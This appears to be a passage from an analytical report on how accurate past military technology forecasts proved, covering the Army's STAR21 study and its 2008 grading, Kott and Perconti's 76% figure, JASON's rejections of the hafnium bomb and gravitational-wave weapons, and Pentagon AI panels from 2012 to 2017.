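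The change began inside DARPA's own research. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a Carnegie Mellon student, trained a small neural network to steer a van, using a few minutes of human driving as examples. By the mid-1990s it could steer at highway speed. The task force had heard Lenat speak about machine learning, but its recommendations focused on expert systems. An appendix on AI research in the armed services listed 149 projects, worth $18.7 million in 1983, with none under the heading of learning.

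The task force can therefore be right about the uses and wrong about the method, but it deserves little credit for the uses, because military needs change slowly and people had known about some of these for a long time. Cushman mentioned a 1961 Army film that showed an automated command post, and observed that field commanders still had few of its features more than twenty years later. A list of desirable machines is useful for deciding what to research, but it is weak evidence that the panel knew what would work.

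How a driverless truck works matters to the military because the method largely determines when the truck will arrive, how much it will cost, and what the Pentagon should buy in the meantime. An agency that expected hand-written rules would train knowledge engineers and buy LISP machines, while one that expected learned models would collect driving data. Parallel computers were a better investment under either method. They eventually became essential to learned models, though mainly as graphics chips that companies had developed for video games.

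The task force deserves more credit for identifying the flaw in its preferred method. It understood that writing rules took people too much work and that programs would have to acquire knowledge from text. Modern language models do learn from text, but they store what they learn as numbers, so they lack the readable rules that the task force valued in expert systems. Everett warned in 1984 that it was "unreasonable and dangerous" to expect AI to solve problems that people did not understand themselves, but he allowed that it might do so in the far future, and in machine vision it did about thirty years later.

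## The Army's 1992 forecast and later studies that measured accuracy

Single cases such as the 1984 study of machine intelligence are weak evidence, partly because whoever retells them chooses which forecasts to score. Grading a whole report is a fairer test, and Army scientists did this in 2008 for STAR21, a study of future technology that the National Research Council had written for the Army. Other researchers have measured larger, mixed collections of technology forecasts and found accuracy rates from 14% to 89%. Much of the difference comes from how they scored the forecasts.

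### What STAR21 covered

In March 1988 the Army's head of research and acquisition asked the Academies' standing board on Army technology to look at least 30 years ahead and identify the advances most likely to matter in ground warfare. The National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992) was the main volume of the resulting series, which included 18 other reports.

Eight technology groups covered fields from computing to weather. Each group forecast which technologies were likely to be available within 10 to 15 years, so that the Army could have them in service by 2020. A separate panel described research trends over 30 years or more. Another eight panels, whose members came mostly from industry, worked out what weapons and equipment the Army could build with the new technologies.

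Some forecasts were specific. The computing group expected that by 2020 soldiers could connect to a network anywhere in the field, walking and running robots would be in use, and depots near the front would design and make their own computer chips. It envisioned a "battle control language" in which a commander could enter a broad order and have a computer write the detailed instructions for each unit. It also thought that unmanned systems might replace the tank as the core weapon of land war.

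### The 2008 review

The Army's chief scientist, Thomas Killion, later asked how well these forecasts had turned out. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, interviewed 19 specialists at the Army Research Office and senior scientists at other Army laboratories, mostly by telephone or email. They sorted 104 topics into five categories:

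| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Computer speed, sensors for biological agents, more efficient diesel engines |
| Progress underestimated | 6 | Computer memory, distributed computing |
| Progress overestimated | 27 | Automatic target recognition, electromagnetic guns, neural networks |
| Wrong | 23 | The battle control language, making chips near the front, neural networks |
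| Missed | 22 | The World Wide Web, wireless communication, information security, very small drones |

The entries add up to 106, apparently because neural networks and free-electron lasers each appear under two headings.

The reviewers also gave each of the 19 sections a letter grade. Ten sections got a B, seven a C and two a D, and the study as a whole got a C. With an A worth four points, the section grades average 2.4, a fairly high C. The grades reflect more than accuracy, since both Ds went to sections on manufacturing that the reviewers complained were too short.

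The graders worked for the Army's laboratories and had some interest in the outcome. They told Lyons and his co-authors that they did not need such studies to follow their own fields, but that the studies helped them defend their budgets. Lyons, a former director of the Army Research Laboratory, graded the section on computing and AI himself, with one colleague. The graders probably weren't trying to make STAR21 look good, since a C is not a flattering grade. But some sections had only one or two graders, and different people could easily have reached a different result.

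### Were all the misses really misses?

The web is the most important miss on the list. It was already running on the internet in 1991, but few people outside research institutions had heard of it. STAR21 predicted worldwide computer networks and soldiers with constant access to information, but not that the public would build and use such a network on an enormous scale, or that soldiers would exchange battlefield lessons online.

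Other misses that the reviewers listed are also doubtful. In the volume that most of them used, the National Research Council wrote that computers and software would become targets in war, and listed information security, electronic viruses and sabotage as parts of the contest. It gave the subject only a few sentences, so "neglected" would be a fairer description than "missed". The reviewers listed three more subjects as missed, although in the same volume the Council warned commanders about information overload, called parallel computing the only promising way to keep increasing computer power, and included a picture of an infrared detector that needed no special cooling.

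One reason is that the interviewees received only the sections on their own fields. Lyons and his co-authors acknowledged that another volume had discussed very small drones, although the drones of 2008 were even smaller. They also noted that satellite navigation appeared in a part of STAR21 they had not reviewed, so a count of misses depends on how much of a report the scorer reads.

### Why the date of grading matters

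The review came 12 years before 2020, the target date for many of the forecasts. It was late enough to judge whether a technology had become available within 10 to 15 years, but too early to call a forecast for 2020 wrong.

STAR21's groups disagreed about neural networks. The computing group saw "no convincing argument" that their resemblance to a brain would make them more intelligent than other programs, though it noted their spectacular successes in recognizing patterns. The electronics group thought that, with enough investment in special chips, neural networks "could bring revolutionary changes to military systems", including autonomous vehicles and image processing. In 2008 the reviewers found that the Army made little use of neural networks and judged the hopes for them too high.

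Four years later a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2020 the Pentagon was using such networks to search drone video. A reviewer in 2020 would have had to credit the electronics group with the right direction, but would still have judged the forecast only partly right. The group had been describing technology for about 2007, and it expected success to come from chips built as neural networks, whereas most of the successful networks were software running on graphics chips.

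This one breakthrough affects several scores, so the 104 topics are not independent tests. The reviewers also marked automatic target recognition as overestimated, because the Army could collect the images but had no good way to interpret them. They wrote that AI had not flourished in weather forecasting, but since 2023 AI models have matched or beaten conventional forecasts on many measures.

Later events have also undercut the grade for military robots. STAR21's computing group expected them to develop as "smart mines", cheap and specialized machines with better and better sensors and means of moving, rather than as mechanical soldiers. It also expected them to be quick to develop but soon obsolete as enemies found countermeasures. The reviewers called this model wrong because the Army of 2008 was using robots mainly to handle roadside bombs and search caves. But in 2020 Azerbaijan destroyed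 Armenian air defenses with flying munitions that circle until they find a target, and since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have used explosive drones in huge numbers. These weapons are much more like flying mines than mechanical soldiers. Legged robots were also on the market by 2020, though armies had done little more than test them.

Some forecasts would score no better if they were graded later. No army makes its chips near the front, and no free-electron laser shoots down missiles. Other forecasts would score worse. The reviewers credited STAR21 with foreseeing a new kind of engine system for ground vehicles because they expected it to happen. They thought the Future Combat Systems, a planned family of Army vehicles, might use a related diesel technology, but the Pentagon cancelled that program in 2009. The reviewers also reported that electromagnetic guns, which fire projectiles with electric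 current instead of explosives, might reach the artillery by 2025. They did not, and the Navy stopped work on its own version in 2021.

Forecasts are best graded on their target dates. Reviewers who grade them earlier can record progress, but should treat any verdict of "false alarm" as provisional.

### How the reviewers explained the errors

Lyons and his co-authors thought that some errors came from the members' biases. If a committee had too many people from one specialty, or one member with very strong views, its forecasts tended to favor that line of work. A committee was also likely to assume that the dominant approach would stay dominant.

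They also blamed the schedule. STAR21 took four years, long enough for some of its subjects to change before it was published. They thought 30 years was "very likely too far" to look ahead, because it was difficult to see much beyond five years in fast-moving fields. They recommended a new forecast every ten years, with each study taking no more than 18 months and covering only a few related technologies.

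Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, added that committees organized by discipline tend to overlook what happens when disciplines combine. Satellite navigation, for example, needed atomic clocks, rockets and microelectronics, while the web needed cheap computers, fiber-optic cables and easy-to-use software. STAR21 had separate groups for computing, electronics and optics, which could explain its largest miss. But Lyons and his co-authors admitted that such combinations are much easier to recognize afterward than to predict.

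Little evidence supports any of these explanations. The reviewers did not compare biased groups with balanced ones, or quick studies with slow ones. Some of the errors also had little to do with technical judgment. STAR21 began during the Cold War and did not anticipate that the Army would spend the 2000s fighting insurgents. Titanium reinforced with silicon carbide fibers, a promising composite, worked well enough that a company built a plant, but the plant closed for lack of sales when the Cold War ended. A better-balanced panel of materials scientists would probably have misjudged the composite's prospects too.

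### The Air Force and Navy studies

The other services ordered similar forecasts in the 1990s, which Lyons and his co-authors described but did not grade:

| | Army, *STAR 21* | Air Force, *New World Vistas* | Navy, *Technology for the United States Navy and Marine Corps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 1992 | 1995 | 1997 |
| Who did it | National Research Council | Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) | National Research Council |
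| Time taken | About four years | Just over a year | One to two years |
| Starting point | Technologies | What the service wanted to be able to do | Both |

The Air Force study covered the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation, all of which the reviewers thought STAR21 had missed or neglected. The SAB had a much easier task than the Army's committee, because the public was already using web browsers by 1995. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence for repeating forecasts often, rather than for the SAB's faster method, which started from military needs.

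Starting from needs also made the Air Force study harder to score. Many of its volumes mixed predictions with recommendations. One described a small missile that an aircraft could fire to destroy an incoming missile, but did not explain why engineers couldn't already build it or which advances would make it possible. If no such missile appears, a reader can't tell whether the board misjudged the technology or the Air Force chose not to buy it. The Navy study avoided some of this confusion by putting its technology forecasts in a separate volume, but the later volumes did not always make clear which weapons depended on which advances.

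### Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, were much more optimistic. Alexander Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti its director. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s or thereabouts:

- a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a policy research group
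- a magazine article by the journalist Richard Newman
- a report by Michael Vickers for a defense think tank
- papers from an Army project on future war, by Robert Scales and others
- *The War in 2020*, a novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters

Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, using only public information. Between four and ten of them assessed each statement, scoring it 1 if it was entirely true, 0 if it was not true at all, and in between if it was partly true. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of simply averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors and to clear published evidence.

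Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a working system that had passed its tests, a product on sale, or even an experimental version in use. They did not require armies to have adopted the technology, because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering.

The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors, networks and cyber weapons, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as guns, armor and vehicles. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 230 times or once in 29, depending on how Kott and Perconti counted partly true statements. Both figures assume that the statements are independent, which is doubtful because many concern the same drones and networks.

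Earlier work found a similar pattern. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright suggested that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful for long enough that forecasters could extend the trend.

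STAR21's computing section got a C, and its most embarrassing misses were the web and wireless communication. This record is compatible with Kott and Perconti's results because they did not count misses. The steady fall in the cost of computing makes it fairly safe to predict that a particular device will work, but it also makes so many uses affordable that forecasters are bound to leave some out. Information technology may therefore be the easiest field in which both to make a correct prediction and to overlook a development.

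### Why another study found 14%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported much less encouraging results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Co-author Carie Mullins had prepared an analysis of past technology forecasts for the defense secretary's office in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

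Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, before or after the predicted year. The horizon is the number of years from the forecast to the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 has a horizon of 20 years, so the event had to happen between 2014 and 2026.

For example, Kott and Perconti took from O'Hanlon's 2000 book the statement that armies would widely use mine-resistant vehicles in 2020. The United States began buying thousands of them in 2007 to protect soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs. The forecast satisfies Kott and Perconti's rule, which has no earliest date, but the vehicles arrived about seven years too early to satisfy Fye and colleagues' rule.

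The stricter rule counts a forecast as wrong if the technology came early, which may seem harsh, especially if the author only meant "by 2020". It suits a buyer deciding when to spend money, because an army that had planned to have such vehicles in 2020 would have sent its soldiers to Iraq without them. A research manager who wants to know which subjects are worth pursuing is better served by the looser rule.

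The rules also differ in what must exist for a forecast to count as a success. Kott and Perconti required only one tested system anywhere in the developed world, whereas Fye and colleagues looked for the specific event in the forecast, such as a stated level of adoption. A prototype usually appears years before wide use, so more forecasts succeed by any given date under the looser standard.

STAR21 makes it possible to see the effect of the rules on a single set of forecasts. Leaving out the misses, the 2008 review has 84 entries. The table applies different rules to them:

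| Rule | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right on timing | "About right" only | 28 of 84, or 33% |
| Arrived at least as fast as forecast | "About right" and "underestimated" | 34 of 84, or 40% |
| Partial credit | The same, plus half a point for each "overestimated" entry | 47.5 of 84, or 57% |
| Right direction | Everything except "wrong" | 61 of 84, or 73% |
| Right on timing, with misses counted as failures | "About right" only | 28 of 106, or 26% |

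These percentages are rough because many of the entries are broad topics with no date. But the result varies from 26% to 73% even though the panel, the forecasts and the graders are the same in every row. Kott and Perconti's own figure rises from 76% to 89% if every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research counts as correct.

The scoring rules probably don't explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different forecasts. Fye and colleagues included non-military technology and excluded forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead, which Kott and Perconti studied. Nobody seems to have scored the 81 statements by the stricter rule, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

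Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti's rule mostly tests whether a technology appears, which is what experts predict well. Of the nine factors that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

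### How far the 76% figure applies to panels

None of Kott and Perconti's five sources was a science advisory panel. Unlike a novelist, who can choose a few vivid machines, a panel has to cover whatever its sponsor asks about. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements that were too vague to assess, and doing the same to a panel report would raise its score too.

Some statements were easy. Two of them predicted that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield and that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Other statements contradicted each other. For example, O'Hanlon expected that no aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, but Peters's novel had one on a gunship. The average therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard statements, and Kott and Perconti gave no baseline, such as the score of someone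 who assumed only that existing prototypes would enter service.

They also removed the forecasters' caveats. If an author had written that a weapon was possible provided that research went well, the assessors treated this as a prediction that the weapon would exist. This may have been unfair to careful authors like O'Hanlon. It also prevents the study from showing whether the forecasters knew which of their predictions were uncertain, which a sponsor would want to know.

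Kott and Perconti considered it a more serious limit that no one had counted the technologies forecasters missed. They wrote that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears, because an enemy may develop the missed technology first. A study that counts only the predictions people made can't measure that risk.

These reservations have had little effect on how the figure is used. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) told a general audience that long-range military predictions were right about 70 to 80% of the time. It began with Vannevar Bush's 1945 view of intercontinental missiles as an example of a famous error, although that forecast was fairly accurate. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, put accuracy at "76% or better" and recommended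 long-term forecasts as a guide for NATO's research, though its summary says that the figure depends on how an accurate forecast is defined. STAR21 is the closer comparison for a panel's work, and its graders thought that about a third of its predictions were right.

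## Proposals that JASON judged unworkable

Most of the forecasts scored so far predicted that a technology would arrive, but government agencies often ask JASON whether a promised device could work at all. According to the news article *'Magical' Gravity Wave Weapons No Threat, Panel Says* (2008), the Pentagon has for decades had JASON examine apparent quackery so that closed-mindedness doesn't cause the Pentagon to miss something important. JASON's reviews of a proposed hafnium explosive in 1999 and of gravitational-wave communication in 2008 have both held up well. Both claims conflicted with known physics by many factors of ten.

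### The hafnium bomb

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus stuck in a high-energy state. Most isomers release their extra energy within a fraction of a second, but one isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years. According to DARPA's budget documents, it holds 10,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) estimates more than 200,000 times. The isomer normally releases this energy over decades, so a weapon would need a way to release it all at once.

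In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that x-rays could trigger the release. They aimed a dental x-ray machine at less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer and counted a few percent more gamma rays than usual at two energies. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) notes that the excess was less than three standard deviations above the background; particle physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

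The idea already had supporters in DARPA, the Air Force and Sandia National Laboratories. In a list of critical technologies, the Pentagon credited hafnium weapons with "the potential to revolutionize all aspects of warfare". In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman describes a 1999 intelligence briefing, shortly before he was due to become chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The briefers suggested that Russia was ahead, because it had a large secret site whose purpose nobody knew. They also mentioned a five-pound grenade with a yield of two kilotons. Five pounds of the pure isomer would store only about 0.7 kilotons, so the grenade would have had to release nearly three times as much energy as it contained.

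Zimmerman already thought the weapon was impossible, but he asked JASON for a review to check his instinct before opposing the weapon. The answer also mattered to his agency because supporters argued that an isomer bomb would not legally be a nuclear weapon and that test-ban treaties would therefore not apply to it. Steven Koonin, a nuclear theorist at Caltech, led the JASON group.

### The physics against it

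Collins's result implied that hafnium nuclei absorbed x-rays about a million times as readily as nuclear theory predicted. The theory predicts a low rate because the isomer has a great deal of spin, the ordinary nucleus has none, and a nucleus cannot easily lose that much spin at once. This difficulty keeps the energy in place for decades, which made the isomer attractive as a store of energy but also very hard to trigger.

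A bomb would also need a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that releases its energy causes at least one more to do so. JASON pointed out that even if such a reaction could start, the material would fly apart too soon, so the explosion was "guaranteed to fizzle". William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, later calculated that the reaction could not start, because the gamma rays would lose too much energy to electrons.

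Herrmannsfeldt also showed that the isomer would be useless as a power source even if Collins was right. By 2002 Collins was reporting one triggered nucleus for about every 600 atoms that absorbed an x-ray in a particular way. At that rate, even on favorable assumptions, putting in 16 units of x-ray energy would yield only about 2.5 units.

Zimmerman recalls asking JASON whether people were likely, within the next 20 years, to be able to make useful amounts of the isomer or to release its energy nearly all at once. By his account, JASON answered no to both questions, a forecast that ran to about 2019. JASON was more cautious about the experiment, calling its result "a priori implausible" and the evidence "inconclusive, at best". It suggested a definitive test at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces very intense x-rays.

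### Two null results and a $30 million budget

Three national laboratories carried out the test at Argonne, near Chicago, with an x-ray source about 100,000 times as intense as Collins's, so the effect should have been enormous. In 2001 the team reported no change in the decay rate (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, *Search for X-ray-induced Acceleration of the Decay of the 31-year Isomer*). Collins objected that aluminum in the sample had blocked the lowest-energy x-rays, so the team repeated the test without aluminum in 2002 and again found no change. Collins reported new positive results from a synchrotron in Japan, but James Carroll, who had left Collins's group, found no effect in several experiments with new collaborators.

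DARPA went ahead anyway. At the end of 2002 it set up a panel, which included Herrmannsfeldt, to study how to manufacture the isomer in quantity, and it budgeted $30 million for isomer work in 2004 and 2005. Herrmannsfeldt begged the panel's chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team to the first meeting, where Collins was due to speak. He recalls the chairman replying that this would be "too disruptive".

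DARPA cut the budget roughly in half in early 2004, as more physicists spoke out. A cover story in The Washington Post's magazine then drew Congress's attention, according to Zimmerman. The American Institute of Physics' *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* reports that committees in both houses recommended rejecting DARPA's request for another $4 million. The House committee was particularly skeptical of research on making the isomer before anyone had shown how to trigger it.

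Even after this, the Air Force funded isomer research by Carroll, and the Department of Energy supported another trigger experiment. A department official told colleagues that the experiment had succeeded, but Zimmerman wrote in 2007 that the results had never appeared. Hartouni (2008), in *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, reviewed the physics for Livermore, one of the three laboratories behind the Argonne tests. Hartouni found that an isomer device would return at most a hundred-thousandth of the energy needed to run its x-ray source, and that this was "not due to engineering limitations".

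JASON's forecast was therefore correct, but it did little to stop the program. Zimmerman had naively expected the report to end the matter, but JASON had written it for an arms control agency, and DARPA did not have to follow it.

### High-frequency gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that spread out from accelerating masses. They pass through matter almost unaffected, and in the 2000s a small group of enthusiasts hoped to use this property by generating waves that vibrated billions of times a second. The engineer Robert Baker's company, Transportation Sciences Corporation, suggested that such waves might be used to see through the Earth and push warheads off course. It described these uses as very theoretical and wanted to test a transmitter and receiver first.

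Staff of an intelligence committee under the Director of National Intelligence asked JASON whether any of this mattered for national security. JASON's October 2008 report concluded that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong", according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Study Debunks Gravitational Wave "Threat"* (2008) quotes the finding that "no foreign threat in HFGW is credible", whether in communication, imaging, propulsion or anything else. (HFGW stands for high-frequency gravitational waves.)

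A standard estimate from general relativity shows why a transmitter is hopeless. If a machine moves energy back and forth inside itself at a rate of P watts, by shaking or spinning heavy parts, the power it gives off as gravitational waves is at most roughly

P² / (3.6 × 10⁵² watts)

The huge number is the fifth power of the speed of light divided by the gravitational constant. If the machine used all the world's electricity, about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, it would emit about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ watts. If it had been running since the beginning of the universe, it would have emitted about a ten-billionth of a joule.

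The formula already includes the gain that supporters hoped to get from making many small devices vibrate in step, which makes the output grow with the square of their number. A resonator could help by letting the same energy move back and forth many times. Even if this raised P a millionfold, the machine would emit less than a trillionth of a milliwatt. The receiver would absorb only a minute fraction of that, because waves that pass easily through the Earth also pass easily through a detector.

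In 2008 nobody had detected a gravitational wave directly, but astronomers had good indirect evidence of how strong the waves are. Decades of observations showed that a pair of orbiting neutron stars was losing energy at the predicted rate, to within a fraction of a percent. The first direct detection came in September 2015, from two black holes that had merged and turned about three times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves. By the time the waves reached Earth, they changed the length of the detector's four-kilometer arms by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. Physicists have since proposed detectors for natural waves at much higher frequencies, to study the early universe, but have not found any such waves.

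Some public money did go to the idea after JASON's report. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a paper, *High-Frequency Gravitational Wave Communications*, in fiscal year 2009, which began the month JASON reported. The agency removed the author's name from the released copy, but a participant in an online discussion, *The Congressional UAP Hearings Debrief*, attributes the paper to Baker. It was one of a series, so it probably cost little, and the agency may have ordered it before seeing JASON's findings.

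### When a physical limit is a good basis for a forecast

A single obstacle that nobody can remove is enough to support a forecast that something is impossible, while a forecast that it will arrive usually depends on many things going right, including budgets, materials and the cooperation of rival services. Engineers can make a better x-ray source, but they can't change how readily a nucleus absorbs x-rays. JASON also had a wide margin for error, since Collins's claim would still have been 1,000 times too high if JASON had been wrong about the hafnium nucleus by a factor of 1,000.

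The method fails when forecasters mistake the limits of their time's engineering for physical limits. In 1940 a National Academy of Sciences committee advised the Navy that gas turbines were hardly feasible for aircraft. It estimated that they would weigh at least 13 pounds per horsepower, compared with 1.1 for piston engines. The committee had assumed that aircraft turbines would be built much like the heavy industrial ones of the day, but no physical law requires a turbine to be heavy. A German jet had flown in secret the year before. Von Kármán, a member of the committee, told General Arnold five years later to plan for supersonic jets. Vannevar Bush's doubts about missiles had a similar weakness, because he based them on the warheads of the time.

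A calculation can also be correct for one process but not apply to another. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He knew that bombarding nuclei with particles used far more energy than it released, because so few of the particles hit a nucleus. He was right about the reactions he had studied, but within six years physicists had discovered fission, in which neutrons can sustain a chain reaction. Supporters of the hafnium bomb could reasonably ask whether JASON was making the same mistake.

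The Argonne experiments were a good answer to this because they would have revealed any mechanism by which x-rays of those energies could trigger the isomer at the reported rate, while a calculation covers only the mechanisms that physicists have thought of. The experiments could not rule out other triggers, such as neutrons. Hartouni considered neutrons separately and found that using them would also result in a net loss of energy.

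JASON has made other negative forecasts with less physics behind them:

| What the panel judged | Main reason | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 1997: lifting and propelling a tiny aircraft by electrostatic force would be very inefficient | Physical limit on the force | In 2018 an MIT aircraft flew about 60 meters using a related method, with an efficiency under 3% | Hit |
| JASON, 1999: no isomer explosive likely within 20 years | Nuclear physics | None is known | Hit |
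| JASON, 2005: laser fusion was unlikely to reach ignition in 2010 | Difficulty of the engineering | It reached ignition in December 2022 | Hit |
| JASON, 2008: no practical use of high-frequency gravitational waves | General relativity | None is known | Hit |
| JASON, 2012: superconducting processors were unlikely to beat ordinary chips within ten years | State of the technology | Ordinary chips remained dominant | Hit |
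| Academy committee, 1940: gas turbines were hardly feasible for aircraft | Weight of existing turbines | Jets were in combat by 1944 | Wrong |

The forecasts about fusion and superconducting chips sensibly applied only up to a given date, since no physical law ruled out either technology. JASON's 2017 doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) were also not based on a physical limit.

### Does selection explain the record?

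The only clear mistake in the table came from a temporary committee that predates the standing panels. No equally clear mistake by JASON is well known, but that is weak evidence that JASON makes none, because much of its work is secret and a cancelled project can't show whether JASON was wrong to reject it. The hafnium forecast is better evidence than most of JASON's forecasts, because other people kept testing the idea.

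How often a panel is right to reject proposals also depends on their quality. If agencies send a panel 20 strange ideas and only one would work, a panel that rejects them all without reading them is right 95% of the time but misses the one that would work. To judge JASON fairly, we would need to know how often it supported unusual ideas that turned out to be good.

In 1982 William Happer, who later served on the hafnium review, proposed at a JASON summer study using a laser to make sodium atoms glow about 90 kilometers above the ground. Telescopes could use the glow as an artificial star to correct for atmospheric blurring. The Pentagon kept the idea secret until 1991, and many of the world's largest telescopes now use it.

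## Deep learning, autonomy and general AI, 2012 to 2026

Between 2012 and 2017 the Pentagon received three panel reports on AI. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) dealt mainly with unmanned vehicles and their software. The board's 2016 summer study also covered systems without vehicles, such as programs for planning supplies or responding to cyber attacks. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) covered deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general range of human cognitive abilities.

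| | DSB, 2012 | DSB, 2016 | JASON, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question from the Pentagon | Where could the armed forces use more autonomy, and what stood in the way? | Which problems had to be solved before they could use more of it? | Did researchers have the elements of general intelligence, and could anyone verify such systems? |
| Who answered | Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory, with ten members | Ruth David, a former head of science at the CIA, and Paul Nielsen, with board members and other experts | JASON members, whom the report does not name |
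| End of briefings | October 2011 | August 2015 | July 2016 |
| Main conclusion | The Pentagon was neglecting proven technology | Autonomy had reached a tipping point, and the Pentagon had to move faster | Deep learning was a revolution, but there was no revolution in AGI |

The terms of reference encouraged enthusiasm. In March 2010 the Pentagon told Murphy and Shields that "perhaps unimagined" degrees of autonomy might now be possible, and asked for a roadmap to achieve them quickly. Three of their panel's ten members worked for defense contractors; others were academic specialists in machine learning, planning and human factors. JASON's sponsor likewise assumed that the Pentagon had to develop a science of general machine intelligence, but JASON rejected that assumption.

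### What the 2012 task force wrote about learning

The 2012 task force named learning as one of six technologies that needed more research. It wrote that programs that learned from data generally did better than programs whose knowledge people had written by hand, such as the expert systems of the 1980s. The leading vehicles in DARPA's driverless races had all relied heavily on learning, but manufacturers of unmanned vehicles still wrote almost all their software by hand.

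The main obstacle was labeling. Before a program could learn to recognize trucks, people had to mark the trucks in many pictures. The task force listed several ways to reduce this work. A program could select only the most informative pictures for labeling, reuse what it had learned on a related problem, or learn from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled data. One sensor could also supply labels for another. For example, a laser scanner's measurements of the ground nearby can be used to train a camera system to judge ground farther away.

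This was good guidance, and researchers still use all of these methods. But the discussion of learning is only about three pages long and does not mention neural networks. About three months later, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which led most computer-vision researchers to switch to deep learning. The task force had to review the relevant technologies, so the omission counts as a miss. It is fairly forgivable, because the best early evidence came from speech recognition, and almost all the task force's listed briefers came from the armed forces, DARPA and defense contractors.

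The task force was cautious about language technology. It called building machines that follow spoken English as well as people do "a very difficult technical challenge" and cited Apple's Siri as an example of the best commercial technology. This was accurate in 2012, and the task force did not predict when the technology would improve.

### The order in which capabilities arrived

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study is easier to score because it sorted capabilities into those already available, likely in the near term, and possible in the long term. It did not define "near term" in years, but readers can still check whether the capabilities arrived in the predicted order.

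| Capability | Placement in 2016 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Near term | In everyday use |
| Transparent decision logic | Near term | Still a research problem for the most capable systems |
| Provably correct behavior from groups of machines | Near term | Possible only in simple cases |
| Understanding of whole scenes | Long term | Available, with errors |
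| General-purpose reasoning | Long term | Available, and very strong in mathematics and programming |
| High-fidelity touch | Long term | Still limited |

The board was right about language and touch, but it expected transparency to come before broad reasoning, and reasoning came first. It also put "explicit and testable knowledge representation" in the near term, so it may have assumed that a machine would need readable knowledge before it could reason about many subjects. Language models learned to reason from examples instead, and their makers still can't fully explain how the models reach an answer.

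Some of the evidence for the tipping point came from companies that sold the technology. The board cited IBM's description of Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments within 30 seconds. In 2018 reporters obtained internal IBM documents that described unsafe recommendations, and IBM later dropped the product.

The board, citing a consulting firm, also wrote that cars able to drive themselves in limited circumstances, such as on freeways in good weather, might be on the road in large numbers by 2017. Many cars could steer themselves on freeways that year, but their drivers had to keep watching the road. JASON went further, writing in its summary that self-driving vehicles were "limited less by technology than by policy". This was wrong. Arizona had welcomed tests since 2015, but Waymo, the company furthest ahead, did not open a fully driverless service to the general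 public there until 2020.

A later chapter of the same JASON report was much more careful. It predicted that driverless military vehicles would need "at least a decade of challenging work" and cited misleading lane markings after roadworks as one difficulty. Almost ten years later, armies still have few such vehicles. Waymo's taxis now provide more than half a million rides a week, but *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the company had paused driverless freeway trips in November after several cars entered a construction closure.

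### Drones in Ukraine

In October 2017, CNA, a research organization that works mainly for the Navy, wrote that the military was "on the cusp of a major technological revolution" in unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons (CNA 2017). The war in Ukraine has been the largest test of such forecasts.

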